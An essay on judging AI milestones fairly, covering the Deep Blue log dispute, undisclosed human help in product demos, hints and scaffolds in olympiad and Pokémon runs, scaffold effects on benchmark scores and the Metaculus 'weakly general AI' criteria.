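IBM hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin to work on Deep Blue full-time from August 1996. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports that Miguel Illescas and several New York grandmasters also tested it. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the machine's chips, says in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005) that Benjamin played Deep Blue every day and took back moves until he found a way to make it go wrong, and the team then worked on the weakness.

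One of Benjamin's lessons concerned files, the columns of the chessboard. Beginners learn to put their rooks on an open file, one with no pawns on it, but the opponent can usually do the same, and then the players trade rooks. Benjamin explained that it can be better to line up the rooks behind a pawn and open the file at the best moment. Hsu's team built a bonus for this into the chips.

Deep Blue did this in game 2. According to the move list in the Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, both its rooks were on the a-file by move 25, and the file opened at move 36. A grandmaster's idea therefore helped to beat Kasparov, but Benjamin had supplied it before the match, as a coach would.

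### The moves that raised suspicion

At move 36 of game 2, Deep Blue could have won pawns by moving its queen to b6, and most programs of the time would have done so. It exchanged pawns instead and then moved its bishop to e4, which took away Kasparov's only chance of counterplay. Kasparov resigned nine moves after the exchange, in a position he could have drawn. He could not understand how a machine could find the bishop move and then miss the draw, and after game 3 he suggested that human players might have been choosing Deep Blue's moves.

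The computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat thought the explanation was obvious to chess programmers. Deep Blue normally spent three minutes on a move but spent about fifteen on the bishop move. It had first rated the queen move higher, but a deeper search showed that Kasparov would get good play in return for his pawns. Campbell confirms that the program gave itself extra time when a move it was considering began to look worse. Deep Blue could search deeply enough to find the advantages of the bishop move, but the drawing line ran a few moves beyond that depth.

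Kasparov's camp found the long pause suspicious. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich place it before move 35, two moves earlier than Schaeffer and Plaat do. A log with times would show which move it preceded. The pause alone can't show whether the machine was searching deeper or grandmasters were conferring, because both would have taken time.

Campbell told the statistician Nate Silver that a bug in game 1 left Deep Blue unable to choose a move, so it picked one at random (*Computer glitch may have led to Deep Blue's historic win*, 2012). This was Deep Blue's 44th and last move of the game, played in a position that was already lost. The Chess Programming Wiki lists it as a rook move to d1. Campbell thought the bug might have given Kasparov a false idea of the machine's abilities. Some retellings, including Finley's in Wired in 2012, identify the random move as the famous one in game 2. That would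 make the best move of the match an accident, which contradicts Schaeffer and Plaat's explanation.

Hsu remembered a second fault in game 1. Just before the match, the team had raised the importance of king safety so much that Deep Blue could no longer tell a very bad position from an extremely bad one. Hsu doesn't say when they corrected this. If they did so that night, the correction would help explain why the machine played so differently the next day.

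### Kasparov's demand for the logs

Kasparov asked to see Deep Blue's logs, the printed records of the lines it had searched and how it had rated them. According to IBM's summary, the 1996 *Rules* required the operator to give the arbiter a computer printout within an hour of each game. Yergin's copy of the 1997 rules has no such clause.

The day before the last game, IBM agreed to place a copy of the logs with a neutral party. After winning the match, it refused to release them to Kasparov or the public, according to *Deep Blue Defeats Kasparov in Game 2*, a repost of a news report from that evening. Chung-Jen Tan, who led IBM's team, denied that Deep Blue had received human help and said that parts of the logs might eventually appear in scientific journals. In an article dated 26 May, Kasparov wrote that he still lacked the complete printouts.

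Benjamin's account is different. Kasparov saw the logs immediately after the match, according to comments posted under Benjamin's name on *Deep Blue's cheating move*, an article by the chess writer Albert Silver (2015). Both accounts could be right if Kasparov saw only part of the logs. Benjamin adds that IBM later put the logs on its website. The game 2 log had reached a computer-chess forum by June 2003, the date of a discussion listed on the Chess Programming Wiki.

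According to Benjamin, the logs show that every move was the program's first choice just before it was played. If the logs are genuine, this is strong evidence that nobody substituted a move. But IBM controlled the records, and one reader objected that it could have altered them before printing. Even genuine logs could still show every move as the program's first choice if an engineer had changed its settings during the game.

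Other evidence supports IBM. The psychologist and chess master Chabris, who was in the Deep Blue control room throughout the match, reported no human intervention (*A Match for All Seasons*, 2002). Albert Silver found that three leading chess programs of 2015 chose Deep Blue's 36th move. They also rated the queen move as good if the bishop move followed it, so the machine had more than one way to win. These programs use better methods than Deep Blue did, so their choice can't prove that the 1997 machine found the move itself, but it does refute the idea that only a person could have found it.

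For years, Kasparov answered "I don't know" when people asked whether Deep Blue had cheated. He later changed his answer to "no", as quoted in Schaeffer's *Kasparov Thinks Deeply about His Battle with a Machine* (2017), a review of Kasparov's book on the match.

Deep Blue therefore very probably chose its own moves. It reached the milestone of beating the world champion in a match, but not the stricter one of doing so with an unaltered program across all six games.

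### The rules six years later

In 2003 Kasparov played another program, Deep Junior, under much more detailed rules, which ChessBase's *Man vs Computer* (2003) prints in full. Under these rules, the operator was a "mechanical extension of the computer", and officials were to use that principle to settle disputes.

| Question | Deep Blue, 1997 | Deep Junior, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| May the team change the program between games? | No clause on this; IBM made changes | Yes, in any way it likes |
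| May it change the program during a game? | Yes, when it is not Kasparov's turn | No, except for supervised repairs and rare corrections of a wrong setting |
| May an expert or outside computer influence the moves? | No explicit ban | No, and the machine may have no outside connection |
| Who decides on draws? | The operator, freely | The operator, who may offer one only if the machine rates the game as nearly drawn |
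| Who receives the log? | No clause on this | The arbiter and a rules committee, in confidence |
| Who receives the program? | No clause on this | The arbiter after each game; Kasparov gets an earlier version |

The 2003 rules still allowed any change overnight. Their main advance was to let the arbiter gather evidence by taking the program used in a game and recreating a disputed position. They also gave Kasparov ten extra minutes if the operator played a wrong move and pressed the clock, and the machine lost the game if the operator did this twice in it. The olympiad's AI track is stricter, since people may only start the run.

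### Demonstrations with people behind them

Product demonstrations rarely have a referee, so the audience depends on the company to disclose what people did. Google Duplex, unveiled in 2018, calls restaurants and other businesses to make bookings in a lifelike voice. The New York Times report *Google's Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* notes that Google's first demonstration did not mention human intervention.

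A year later Google told the newspaper that people in a call centre started about 25% of the calls. Reports differ on how many more calls needed human help. Engadget's *Many Google Duplex calls are from real people instead of AI* (2019) reports that 15% of calls needed human intervention, which would leave 60% to the machine alone. SlashGear's *Google Duplex Often Uses Humans To Make Its Calls* applies the 15% only to calls that the AI began, which would leave about 64% (0.75 × 0.85).

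In the newspaper's own test, people completed three of the four successful bookings. That is a much higher share than Google's figures imply, but the sample is very small. If people handled 36% of calls at random, they would handle at least three out of four about one time in seven. People also made some calls for reasons other than AI failure. Android Authority (2019) reported Google's later explanation that it passed some requests to a person if the name sounded like a prank or the restaurant was in a hotel. Duplex could make bookings by itself, but the service as a whole mixed operating, rescue and substitution.

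In December 2023 Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to watch a person's hands and talk about them in real time. Google had given the model still images and written prompts. It disclosed in a caption that it had shortened the delays and answers, but it published the prompts elsewhere. In one scene Gemini appears to recognise rock, paper, scissors from silent gestures. Gemini did recognise the game, but the real prompt, which the video left out, showed it the hand positions together and included the hint that it was a game.

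At an event in October 2024, Tesla's humanoid Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests while people controlled some of their actions remotely. Tesla did not make this clear to the audience as a whole, though a voice from one robot told a guest that a human was assisting it. The demonstration still showed that the robots' hands could hold a cup, and press reports credited the walking to AI. But guests who didn't know about the remote control could have wrongly concluded that the robots could tend bar by themselves.

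In May 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the video game Pokémon Blue on a public livestream run by an independent engineer, Joel Z. He had changed the surrounding software during the run, and he disclosed one piece of near-direct help. He had told the model that, because of a bug in the game, the player must speak to a certain character twice to get a key. A second run, with the software unchanged throughout, also finished the game and took about half as long. The first run would fail a rule against steering, but the second is good evidence that the model and its software did not need help along the way.

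### Restarts, selected runs and the word "wrong"

Restarting a failed run can be operating or steering, depending on the reason. Suppose a system solves a problem in 30% of its runs. If a power cut stops one run in ten at random and engineers start that run again, the chance of a solution is still 30%. But if an engineer can recognise a run that will fail and replace it once, the chance rises to 1 − 0.7², or 51%, even though the engineer has contributed no mathematics.

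Restarting a machine can look suspicious even when the reason is legitimate. Deep Blue crashed during the 1996 match because its chips had arrived only three weeks earlier, and Campbell admits that the team had not fully explained to Kasparov that the machine might need restarting. The 2003 rules required the team to restore Deep Junior as closely as possible to its earlier state while its clock ran and a technical official kept a record. A similar rule for language models would let engineers resume from the last saved point after a fault but would count starting over as a new attempt.

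A rule that covers only the run itself doesn't restrict which run people choose to report after the machine has finished. If a developer films ten attempts and publishes only the best, the film may be enough for a milestone about what a machine can do at least once, but judging a milestone about reliability also requires the other nine attempts.

Telling a system that its answer is wrong can considerably raise its chance of success, even though this reveals neither the right answer nor the error. Suppose a model is choosing between three answers, which have a 40%, 35% and 25% chance of being right. With one attempt, it succeeds 40% of the time. If a person says "wrong" after a mistake and lets it try again, its chance rises to 75%, and a second "wrong" followed by a third attempt makes success certain.

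A message such as "check your work" can be harmless if it doesn't depend on the answer. When software sends it after every solution, it doesn't reveal whether the solution is right, but a person who sends it only after a wrong solution reveals the error. Feedback that every contestant gets, as in the programming olympiad, is also fair. Mathematicians who work with AI on open problems routinely correct it, so the question there is how to share the credit.

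### Evidence that nobody intervened

Benjamin asked why IBM should have to prove a negative. That is a fair question for an accuser with no evidence, but the developer can usually collect the evidence beforehand with little effort, and nobody can recreate all of it afterwards. IBM was also both Kasparov's opponent and the match's sponsor. Schaeffer and Plaat did not doubt the officials' integrity but pointed out that IBM was paying all of them.

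A log is most convincing when a neutral party receives it as the machine writes it. Failing that, the developer can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anybody altered the file. This reveals later edits, but not false entries that were already in the log.

Observers can see things that a log leaves out, such as an engineer typing or a telephone call, but only if they are in the right place. Someone watching the chessboard sees only the operator, and someone in the control room may not notice a connection to another building. Chabris's testimony is valuable because he was in the control room, though one witness can't watch every screen.

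Observers have less to watch if the machine is sealed. The organiser copies the program before the start, cuts the machine's outside connections and lets nobody touch it until the end. Kaggle does this routinely. Sealing a model that runs on thousands of chips in a company's data centre is much harder, because maintenance staff and network connections are part of normal operation there.

Having outsiders repeat a result can make up for weak records of the original event. Kasparov proposed a ten-game rematch with an independent organiser, and wanted the logs of ten Deep Blue games played beforehand in front of his representative. IBM declined and retired the machine. If observers had seen the same program find the bishop move again, there would have been little left to support the accusation. A different move would have been harder to interpret, because a search spread over hundreds of chips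 can vary slightly with their timing.

Outsiders could check how often people handle bookings for a service like Duplex simply by making more calls. Out of twenty bookings, people would handle about seven if Google's figures were right, but about fifteen if the newspaper's small test was typical. The testers would have to choose the restaurants themselves, count the failures too, and make sure Google couldn't tell their calls from anyone else's.

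## If software around the model does part of the work, whose achievement is it?

A program can send a message such as "check your work" as easily as a person can, and a program that does so is part of the scaffold around the model. A scaffold can run for hours without human input, so a result can satisfy every rule against human intervention and still depend heavily on the work of the people who wrote the software.

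An earlier example was to find every positive integer n such that n + 2 divides n² + 10. Suppose the model writes in its first draft that n + 2 must divide 14, and concludes that n is 0, 5 or 12. The scaffold sends this draft back to the model with instructions to criticise it as a strict grader would. The model's criticism is that 0 isn't positive and that the draft never shows where the 14 came from. The scaffold passes this criticism back to the model, which drops the 0 and adds the missing algebra. Once the solution has passed several checks, the scaffold submits it.

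The model produced all the mathematics. The scaffold only passed text back and forth and counted the checks, but without it the model would have submitted a wrong answer.

### Five olympiad problems with a public model

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) applied a loop of this kind to the 2025 olympiad. Google's public Gemini 2.5 Pro had averaged only 13.3 points out of 42 in the MathArena test, even though it picked the best of 32 proofs for each problem. Inside the loop, the same model solved five of the six problems, as many as the OpenAI and Google systems that reached gold.

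The loop works like this:

1. The model writes a solution and then, in a second call, tries to improve it.
2. The model receives the solution again, this time with instructions to act as an olympiad grader. It sorts any faults into critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where a step may be true but the proof doesn't establish it. After a gap, it assumes the step is true and checks the rest.
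3. The model revises the solution in light of the report, and the new version goes back to step 2.
4. The program accepts a solution that passes the check five times and gives up on one that keeps failing.

Suppose a flawed proof has a 50% chance of passing one check. If the checks are independent, it has a 3% chance of passing five in a row (0.5⁵). A sound proof that passes each check 95% of the time passes all five 77% of the time, and otherwise goes back for an unnecessary revision. Real checks are not independent, because the grader is the same model that wrote the proof and may miss the same mistake every time.

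The loop also can't supply an idea that the model lacks. Huang and Yang ran it with Grok 4 and GPT-5 too, and all three models solved Problems 1 to 5 and failed on Problem 6. Gemini's attempt at that problem relied on a false claim about where a tile could lie.

Huang and Yang published these proofs in full, but nobody from the olympiad marked them. Their reported accuracy of 85.7% corresponds to 36 points. Five full solutions are worth 35, so the score presumably includes a point for Problem 6. The two tests also weren't held to the same computing budget. The rise from 13.3 points therefore shows that the loop helped a great deal, but not how much of the gain a plain best-of-n run could have matched with the same amount of computing.

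Even a newer model had trouble without such a loop. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro, when asked directly, could find the right answers on the same exam but lost marks because its proofs often had errors and gaps.

### The hints

In the first two versions of their paper, Huang and Yang gave the model hints on two problems. They told it to solve Problem 1 by induction, which proves each case from the one before, and Problem 2 by analytic geometry, which uses coordinates. Without those two problems, the model would have scored 21 points, enough for bronze but far below the 35 needed for gold.

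The olympiad was over by then, and anyone could look up the solutions. In the comments on *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), a betting market where the result did not count, the market's creator argued that people who know the solutions can nudge a model towards them, subtly or otherwise. Partly as a joke, the creator said that the prompting strategy "give it the solution in prompt and ask it to repeat it" would solve all six problems.

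Being told to "use induction" helps because it identifies a method that suits this particular problem, though it is far less than a solution and students learn the method early. If there are eight standard methods and only one leads to a proof, a hint that names it saves the model from trying up to seven others. Huang and Yang defended their work on similar grounds, saying that the hints narrowed the search without giving any insight specific to the problem.

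Their third version supports their claim. They removed the hints, changed nothing else in the code, and got correct solutions to both problems using more computing. In the fourth version, Grok 4 and GPT-5 solved all five problems without hints. The hints had therefore saved the model computing it could have done itself. The first version should still not count toward a milestone with a tight budget or deadline, because saving computing can decide the result there.

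Google gave Gemini Deep Think general hints that applied to the whole exam. Each of Huang and Yang's hints named a method for one problem, so somebody had to look at that problem before giving the hint.

Removing two sentences doesn't settle the broader charge, since people who knew the answers could also have shaped the general prompts. The 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students was a better test, because Huang and Yang had already published their code when it took place. MathArena ran that code on the new problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It scored 94.5%, which would have placed third among 434 contestants. Without the loop, the same model scored 57.7%, which would have placed 92nd.

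Nobody could have tuned the published prompts to the university contest's problems. The market's creator had set a different test, promising to pay the losing yes bettors double their missed winnings if the same prompts and models earned gold or nearly gold at the 2026 olympiad. The university contest doesn't meet that condition, but the result there addresses most of the worry behind it, because prompts that only leaked the 2025 olympiad solutions to the models probably couldn't have produced a third place on different problems.

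### Language models play Pokémon

The scaffolds in the Pokémon runs gave the models much more specific help than a checking loop like this one, which contains no knowledge of any particular problem. Pokémon Red and Blue are nearly identical role-playing games from the 1990s in which the player explores towns and caves, trains a team of creatures and beats a series of gym leaders. Children can finish them, but the language models of early 2025 read the screen badly and lost track of what they had done.

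David Hershey of Anthropic ran a livestream of Claude playing Pokémon Red, which inspired Joel Z's livestream of Gemini playing Pokémon Blue. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (Bradshaw, 2025) compared the two that April, when Gemini had got nearly twice as far in about a third as many actions. But Gemini had more detailed labels on its screen and a map in text form. On 14 April Joel Z also added another copy of Gemini to find routes, and this helper got the model through a maze it had been stuck in. Joel Z asked viewers not to treat the run as a benchmark.

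Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026), in *The PokeAgent Challenge*, describe the three best-known scaffolds as they stood in mid-2025:

| | Claude | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information besides the picture | Location, walkable squares, state of the team | Positions of objects, properties of each square, where the player can walk | Location, state of the team, money, colours of squares |
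| Tools | Route-finder, knowledge base | Route-finding helper, ability to write and run code | Buttons, a map it builds itself |
| Memory | Summaries in files | Notepad and map markers | List of goals and notepad |
| Completed game | Red, May 2026 (Opus 4.7) | Blue, May 2025 (2.5 Pro) | Red, by August 2025 (GPT-5; an earlier OpenAI model had already finished it) |
| Reported effort | No comparable total | 406 hours | 6,470 steps |

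The figures in the last row can't be ranked, because one is in hours and the other is in steps. Karten and colleagues point out that different projects also mean different things by "step", "action" and "turn". Pressing 3,000 buttons takes 1,000 steps if the model can press three per step, but 3,000 steps if it is limited to one. Hours are also hard to compare, because all three livestreams froze the game while the model was thinking, so the total depends partly on how quickly a company's servers respond.

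Even two Claude runs are hard to compare. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026), a post that Bradshaw edited, recounts how Opus 4.6 got stuck for months in Victory Road, a cave near the end of the game, because it could not recognise the floor switches in the boulder puzzles. For Opus 4.7, Hershey added a zoom tool and a way to store screenshots. The new model could see the switches without zooming, so the post mostly credits its better vision. But the new scaffold also allowed more button presses per step, which one reader thought mattered more than the zoom tool. Hershey had also removed some help over time, including a second copy of Claude that criticised the first. Nobody seems to have run the older models with the newer software, which would have helped to separate the causes.

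Karten and colleagues ran that kind of controlled comparison on a shorter task. They put five models in the same scaffold and had them play Pokémon Emerald as far as the first gym leader, with the game running continuously. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes, so a single run would have been a poor measure of its speed. Average human players took 1 hour 22 minutes.

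Without a scaffold, leading models completed effectively none of the route. Programming software such as Anthropic's Claude Code did not help enough either, because models using it lost track of where they were in the game. Entrants in the contest built their own systems, and their ranking depended on whether time or steps were counted. The winner took 40 minutes and 1,608 steps, while the fifth-place team needed only 649 steps.

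### One model in several scaffolds

CORE-Bench asks an AI system to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project, tested models on it with a standard scaffold called CORE-Agent. After Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, reported much better results with Claude Code, the Princeton team reran the comparison. Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, gives most of these scores, and the leaderboard's page on *Claude Code* supplies the one for Opus 4.1 with that scaffold:

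| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +36 |

The older Opus 4.1 beats Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent but loses to it by 36 points in Claude Code. The leaderboard's page on *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* also lists a score of 33% in a third, more general scaffold, so that model's scores span 45 points. The leaderboard lists a cost of about $87 for the Claude Code run and $169 for the CORE-Agent run, so extra spending doesn't explain why Opus 4.5 scored higher in Claude Code.

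The team later raised the score from 78% to 95% by correcting the grading of eight tasks and removing one that nobody could reproduce, so that part of the improvement did not come from the scaffold.

A difference of 36 points is unusually large, but smaller ones are common. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined public results on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to repair. Scores for the same model in several scaffolds typically spanned 15.6 percentage points, while scores for the same scaffold with several models typically spanned 12.0. Some of this variation comes from noise or unannounced changes, since repeat entries with the same model and scaffold typically differed by 5.4 points.

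Scaffolds change the ranking of models more on some tests than on others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models, with values near 1 meaning close agreement. Agreement was only 0.15 on a test of using websites but about 0.85 on the hard version of CORE-Bench, so the reversal between the two Opus models may be unusual even for CORE-Bench.

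### Three ways to assign credit

When a model and the software around it need each other, subtracting the model's solo score from the combined score gives the software all the credit for their joint contribution, because the software was added second. On the university contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% alone and 94.5% with the loop, so subtraction would credit the loop with 36.8 points. In Pokémon Emerald, the models got almost nowhere alone, so the same method would give the scaffold nearly all the credit, even though it couldn't have finished the route without a model.

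One alternative is to credit the model with whatever it achieves in any scaffold. Huang and Yang lean toward this view when they describe their loop as bringing out abilities the models already had. This approach suits forecasters, because an ability that a simple loop brings out this year may well be part of an ordinary product next year. But it overstates what a user gets by asking the model once.

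The help a scaffold can give also has no obvious limit. A discussion under Bradshaw's comparison mentions PokeBotBad, a program that finished Pokémon Red in 1 hour 48 minutes in 2017 without a language model. If a scaffold contained enough of that program, any model inside it would appear to play brilliantly.

Crediting the whole system avoids this problem. Credit for the five olympiad solutions then goes to Gemini 2.5 Pro together with Huang and Yang's software, so the two researchers, who are outside Google, get a share. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends this approach when the system is what people will actually use. However, the result predicts little about how the same model would perform in other software, or how the same software would perform on other tasks.

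The remaining option is to credit the model only for what it does in a standard scaffold, as Karten and colleagues did with their five models. This is the fairest way to compare models if the scaffold suits them all equally well. Kapoor's team assumed it would until the Opus 4.5 result made them doubt it. One of their explanations is that Anthropic had tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code. Another is that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

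Standards also change. Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026, and scores rose significantly, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. A bet on a score "under Epoch's standard setup" would have to name the version. Choosing the best scaffold for each model is also imperfect, because it risks tuning the software to the test, as Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* warns.

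The best way to divide credit is to ask whether the scaffold would help with an unrelated task. Huang and Yang's loop worked on a university contest that was new to it, which suggests that the model supplied the mathematics and the loop supplied a general method of checking. A list of which squares a Pokémon character can walk on is useless outside the game, and it supplies some of the visual information that the model was bad at extracting. Gemini's first victory is therefore an achievement of the whole system much more than the olympiad solutions are.

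### When the scaffold moves inside the model

Developers increasingly train models to do what scaffolds used to do. Google trained Deep Think to explore several solutions at once, and OpenAI's o3 learned to test its own programs. A rule against scaffolds would accept both and reject Huang and Yang's loop, even though much of the work is the same. It would also favour companies that can train a model over outsiders who can only write software around one.

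The official leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of small video games, reports only the scores of models that developers offer to everyone through a general-purpose interface, with no scaffold designed for the games. Other entries go on a separate community leaderboard. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the aim is to measure the intelligence of the AI rather than that of the people who prepared it for the test. Under this rule, a company may still run any general checking loop behind the interface, and outsiders may not be able to tell.

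A model can also write its own scaffold. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, had models build one for ARC-AGI-3, try it on five games and revise it twice. Across 27 such attempts, the results ranged from zero to nearly the maximum, and they improved more on the five practice games than on games the models had not practised on. If a model builds software that works, there is a good case for crediting it with the software's part of the work as well as its own. But results currently vary too much to assume that a model could have replaced the people who programmed its scaffold.

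Even without a scaffold, a model's result doesn't come from reasoning alone. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* reports that Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, from screenshots alone, with no maps or navigation aids. Anthropic published no protocol, so qingze built a scaffold with little more than screenshots, buttons and a notepad, as described in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. Fable 5 won the first gym badge in 1,785 turns for $65.40, which supports Anthropic's claim for the early part of the game.

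The model was told not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon, but the logs showed that by turn 78 it was already predicting which creature its rival would choose. It also wrote down an errand, including the city to visit and the person to see, 141 turns before the game assigned it. The model had learned much of a walkthrough in training, and most people would object to a scaffold that contained one.

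## Does a specialised system meet a milestone meant for a general one?

IBM built Deep Blue only to play chess, so its victory over Kasparov gave people little reason to expect that a computer would soon translate a novel. The sceptical forum post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* makes the same point: "On the wrong benchmark, a calculator is superintelligent." Someone who wants a milestone to track AI as a whole may therefore ask for a general-purpose system, such as Claude Fable 5, which finished Pokémon FireRed and can also write software and solve olympiad problems.

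Some evidence suggests that general models improve at many things together. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, describes Anthropic's tests with a four-legged robot. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks, and people working with AI help needed 181 minutes for the whole set. In May 2026, Opus 4.7, working alone, did all but one of them in 9 minutes 35 seconds. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributes the improvement to scaling up a general-purpose line of models. But models released months apart differ in more than size, so we can't tell from this comparison which change helped.

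A system that can solve some kinds of problem may fail at others, even within mathematics. In the Sequoia Capital interview, OpenAI's Noam Brown described a Stanford mathematics professor who had asked about the same problem each time the company released a reasoning model. The 2025 olympiad model couldn't solve it either, but it recognised that it couldn't.

### How specialised were the olympiad systems?

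The 2024 systems were specialised even within mathematics, one for geometry and one for everything else, and Google DeepMind added their scores. AlphaProof's three solutions were worth 21 points, one short of that year's threshold for silver. If the rules had required a single system, AlphaProof would have earned a bronze.

OpenAI, by contrast, presented its 2025 result as the product of general methods. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces Alexander Wei's statement that the company had not used a "narrow, task-specific methodology". Wei credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and giving the model more computing power while it worked on each problem. Brown added that it "isn't an IMO-specific model", and contrasted it with the Go, poker and Diplomacy programs, each of which researchers had spent years building for a single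 domain.

Brown, who had worked on poker and Diplomacy programs, said in the Sequoia Capital interview that the team didn't want another system that could do only one task. He said OpenAI had used, or planned to use, all of the techniques elsewhere. Sheryl Hsu said there was nothing "very bespoke to IMO" in the work. Wei said the ideas had started coming together about six months earlier and the final push for that year's olympiad took a couple of months.

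Most of these remarks are about the techniques, and a general technique can produce a specialised system. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by one method, but a separately trained network played each game. OpenAI's model was at least a language model and not a dedicated prover. But Hsu only hoped to apply the techniques to other kinds of reasoning, and Brown called that the next step. The interview contains no results outside mathematics.

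Google disclosed more preparation. Besides the curated solutions and general hints, Luong and Lockhart say this version of Gemini received extra training with methods that could use more "multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data". They don't say how many of the curated solutions came from olympiads.

The companies' statements don't establish that OpenAI entered a general model and Google a specialised one. A model can train heavily on mathematics without being specific to the IMO. OpenAI didn't publish its training data or say how much of it came from past contests, and Google's model may look more specialised partly because Google disclosed more. Outsiders also can't tell whether either olympiad version was worse than its parent model at other work.

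### A written rule for "weakly general AI"

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has a question that tries to put generality into its resolution criteria. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asks for the date on which somebody devises, tests and publicly announces a single system that can do all of the following:

- Conversation: it reliably passes a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, of the kind that would have won the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest.
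- Language: it scores at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, the solver must work out that "it" means the trophy.
- Mathematics: working from images of the pages, it reaches the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American university entrance exam. Its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
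- Games: it learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the picture and the standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms of the first level after less than 100 hours of play.

Most educated adults could do these things, and by 2020 specialised programs already did well at some of them. The difficulty was that one "unified" system had to do them all.

Under the criteria, a system is unified if it is integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem, or report its progress and name objects while it plays a game. This requirement is meant to exclude systems "cobbled together" from subsystems specialised for tasks like these, not to test introspection.

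A system can match a milestone's example without meeting its aim. Suppose a game-playing program sends a record of its moves to a language model, which turns the record into a fluent commentary. The combined system reports its progress and names objects, but the language model had no role in playing the game. I would reject it, because the aim is explicit in the criteria and the commentary is only an example of what integration might look like. But a judge who saw only the commentary couldn't tell that the language model hadn't helped play the game.

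### Why the question is still open

Metaculus still listed Anthony's question as unresolved in the second half of 2026. The median forecast from about 1,800 forecasters was 3 September 2027, only about six weeks earlier than the October 2025 median of 17 October 2027, despite months of rapid progress.

The Atari game is one obstacle. *TopoExplore* (2026) tests two programs designed for exploration, the new TopoExplore and the older Go-Explore. TopoExplore reached all 24 rooms in 60% of runs and Go-Explore in 62%, and their median successful runs took 43 million and 42 million frames. At the normal speed of 60 frames a second, that is nearly 200 hours of play, about twice the 100-hour limit. Even these specialised programs usually need too much practice, and neither could take the SAT.

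Finishing the first level wouldn't be enough, because a player can do that after visiting only 15 of the 24 rooms, according to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026). A video of a model reaching level two could look like success even if the model had left nine rooms unexplored.

A language model that has read much of the web has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, so it could fail the SAT condition even with full marks. Its developer could train a model without those exams, but has little commercial reason to do so. Somebody also needs to organise the conversation test. The question can therefore stay open after a company becomes able to build a qualifying system, because nobody builds and tests one.

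Some observers think the event the question was meant to date has already happened. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, an essay about OpenAI's computer-using agent, calls the question "resolved in spirit" since 2020, citing GPT-3 and Agent57. GPT-3 was a language model, and Agent57 was a DeepMind program that learned Atari games. Neither could do the other's tasks, so if the unified clause has any effect, it must rule out counting their abilities together.

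Blockchain News gives a similar tally in its summary of a March 2026 post by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI. It credits GPT-4 with passing an equivalent of the conversation test and says the remaining hurdle is an old Atari game, such as Breakout or Space Invaders. The actual criteria specify *Montezuma's Revenge*, which is much harder for a learning program. DeepMind's 2015 Atari system beat people at Breakout but scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

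A market on Manifold, a play-money betting site, was meant to avoid these details. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* took its milestone from the Metaculus question, whose median forecast was then 18 October 2025, but required industry experts to agree that somebody had reached it. One trader bet on no because of the Atari game and the requirement for a unified system. Another wanted to bet but refused to rely on "industry experts", whom they considered biased. It was unclear who counted as an expert and how far Metaculus's strict list of tests still applied.

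### Tools, routers, fine-tuning and ensembles

Few current systems are as clearly separate as GPT-3 and Agent57. If a language model passes a chess position to a chess engine and reports the engine's move, the model has recognised the task and chosen a suitable tool. That is a useful general ability, but the engine found the move. Using a calculator on the SAT is less of a problem, because students may use one for part of the exam and must still decide what to calculate. If a model called a ready-made program to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, that program would be a specialised subsystem, even if it were called a tool.

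A router reads each request and sends it to one of several models. If it sends exam papers to a mathematics model and games to a game-playing model, the unified clause should exclude the result. When GPT-5 launched in ChatGPT in 2025, it had a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. Both models were general, and the choice depended mainly on how much reasoning a question needed. The clause should not exclude this kind of routing, which is a way of saving money.

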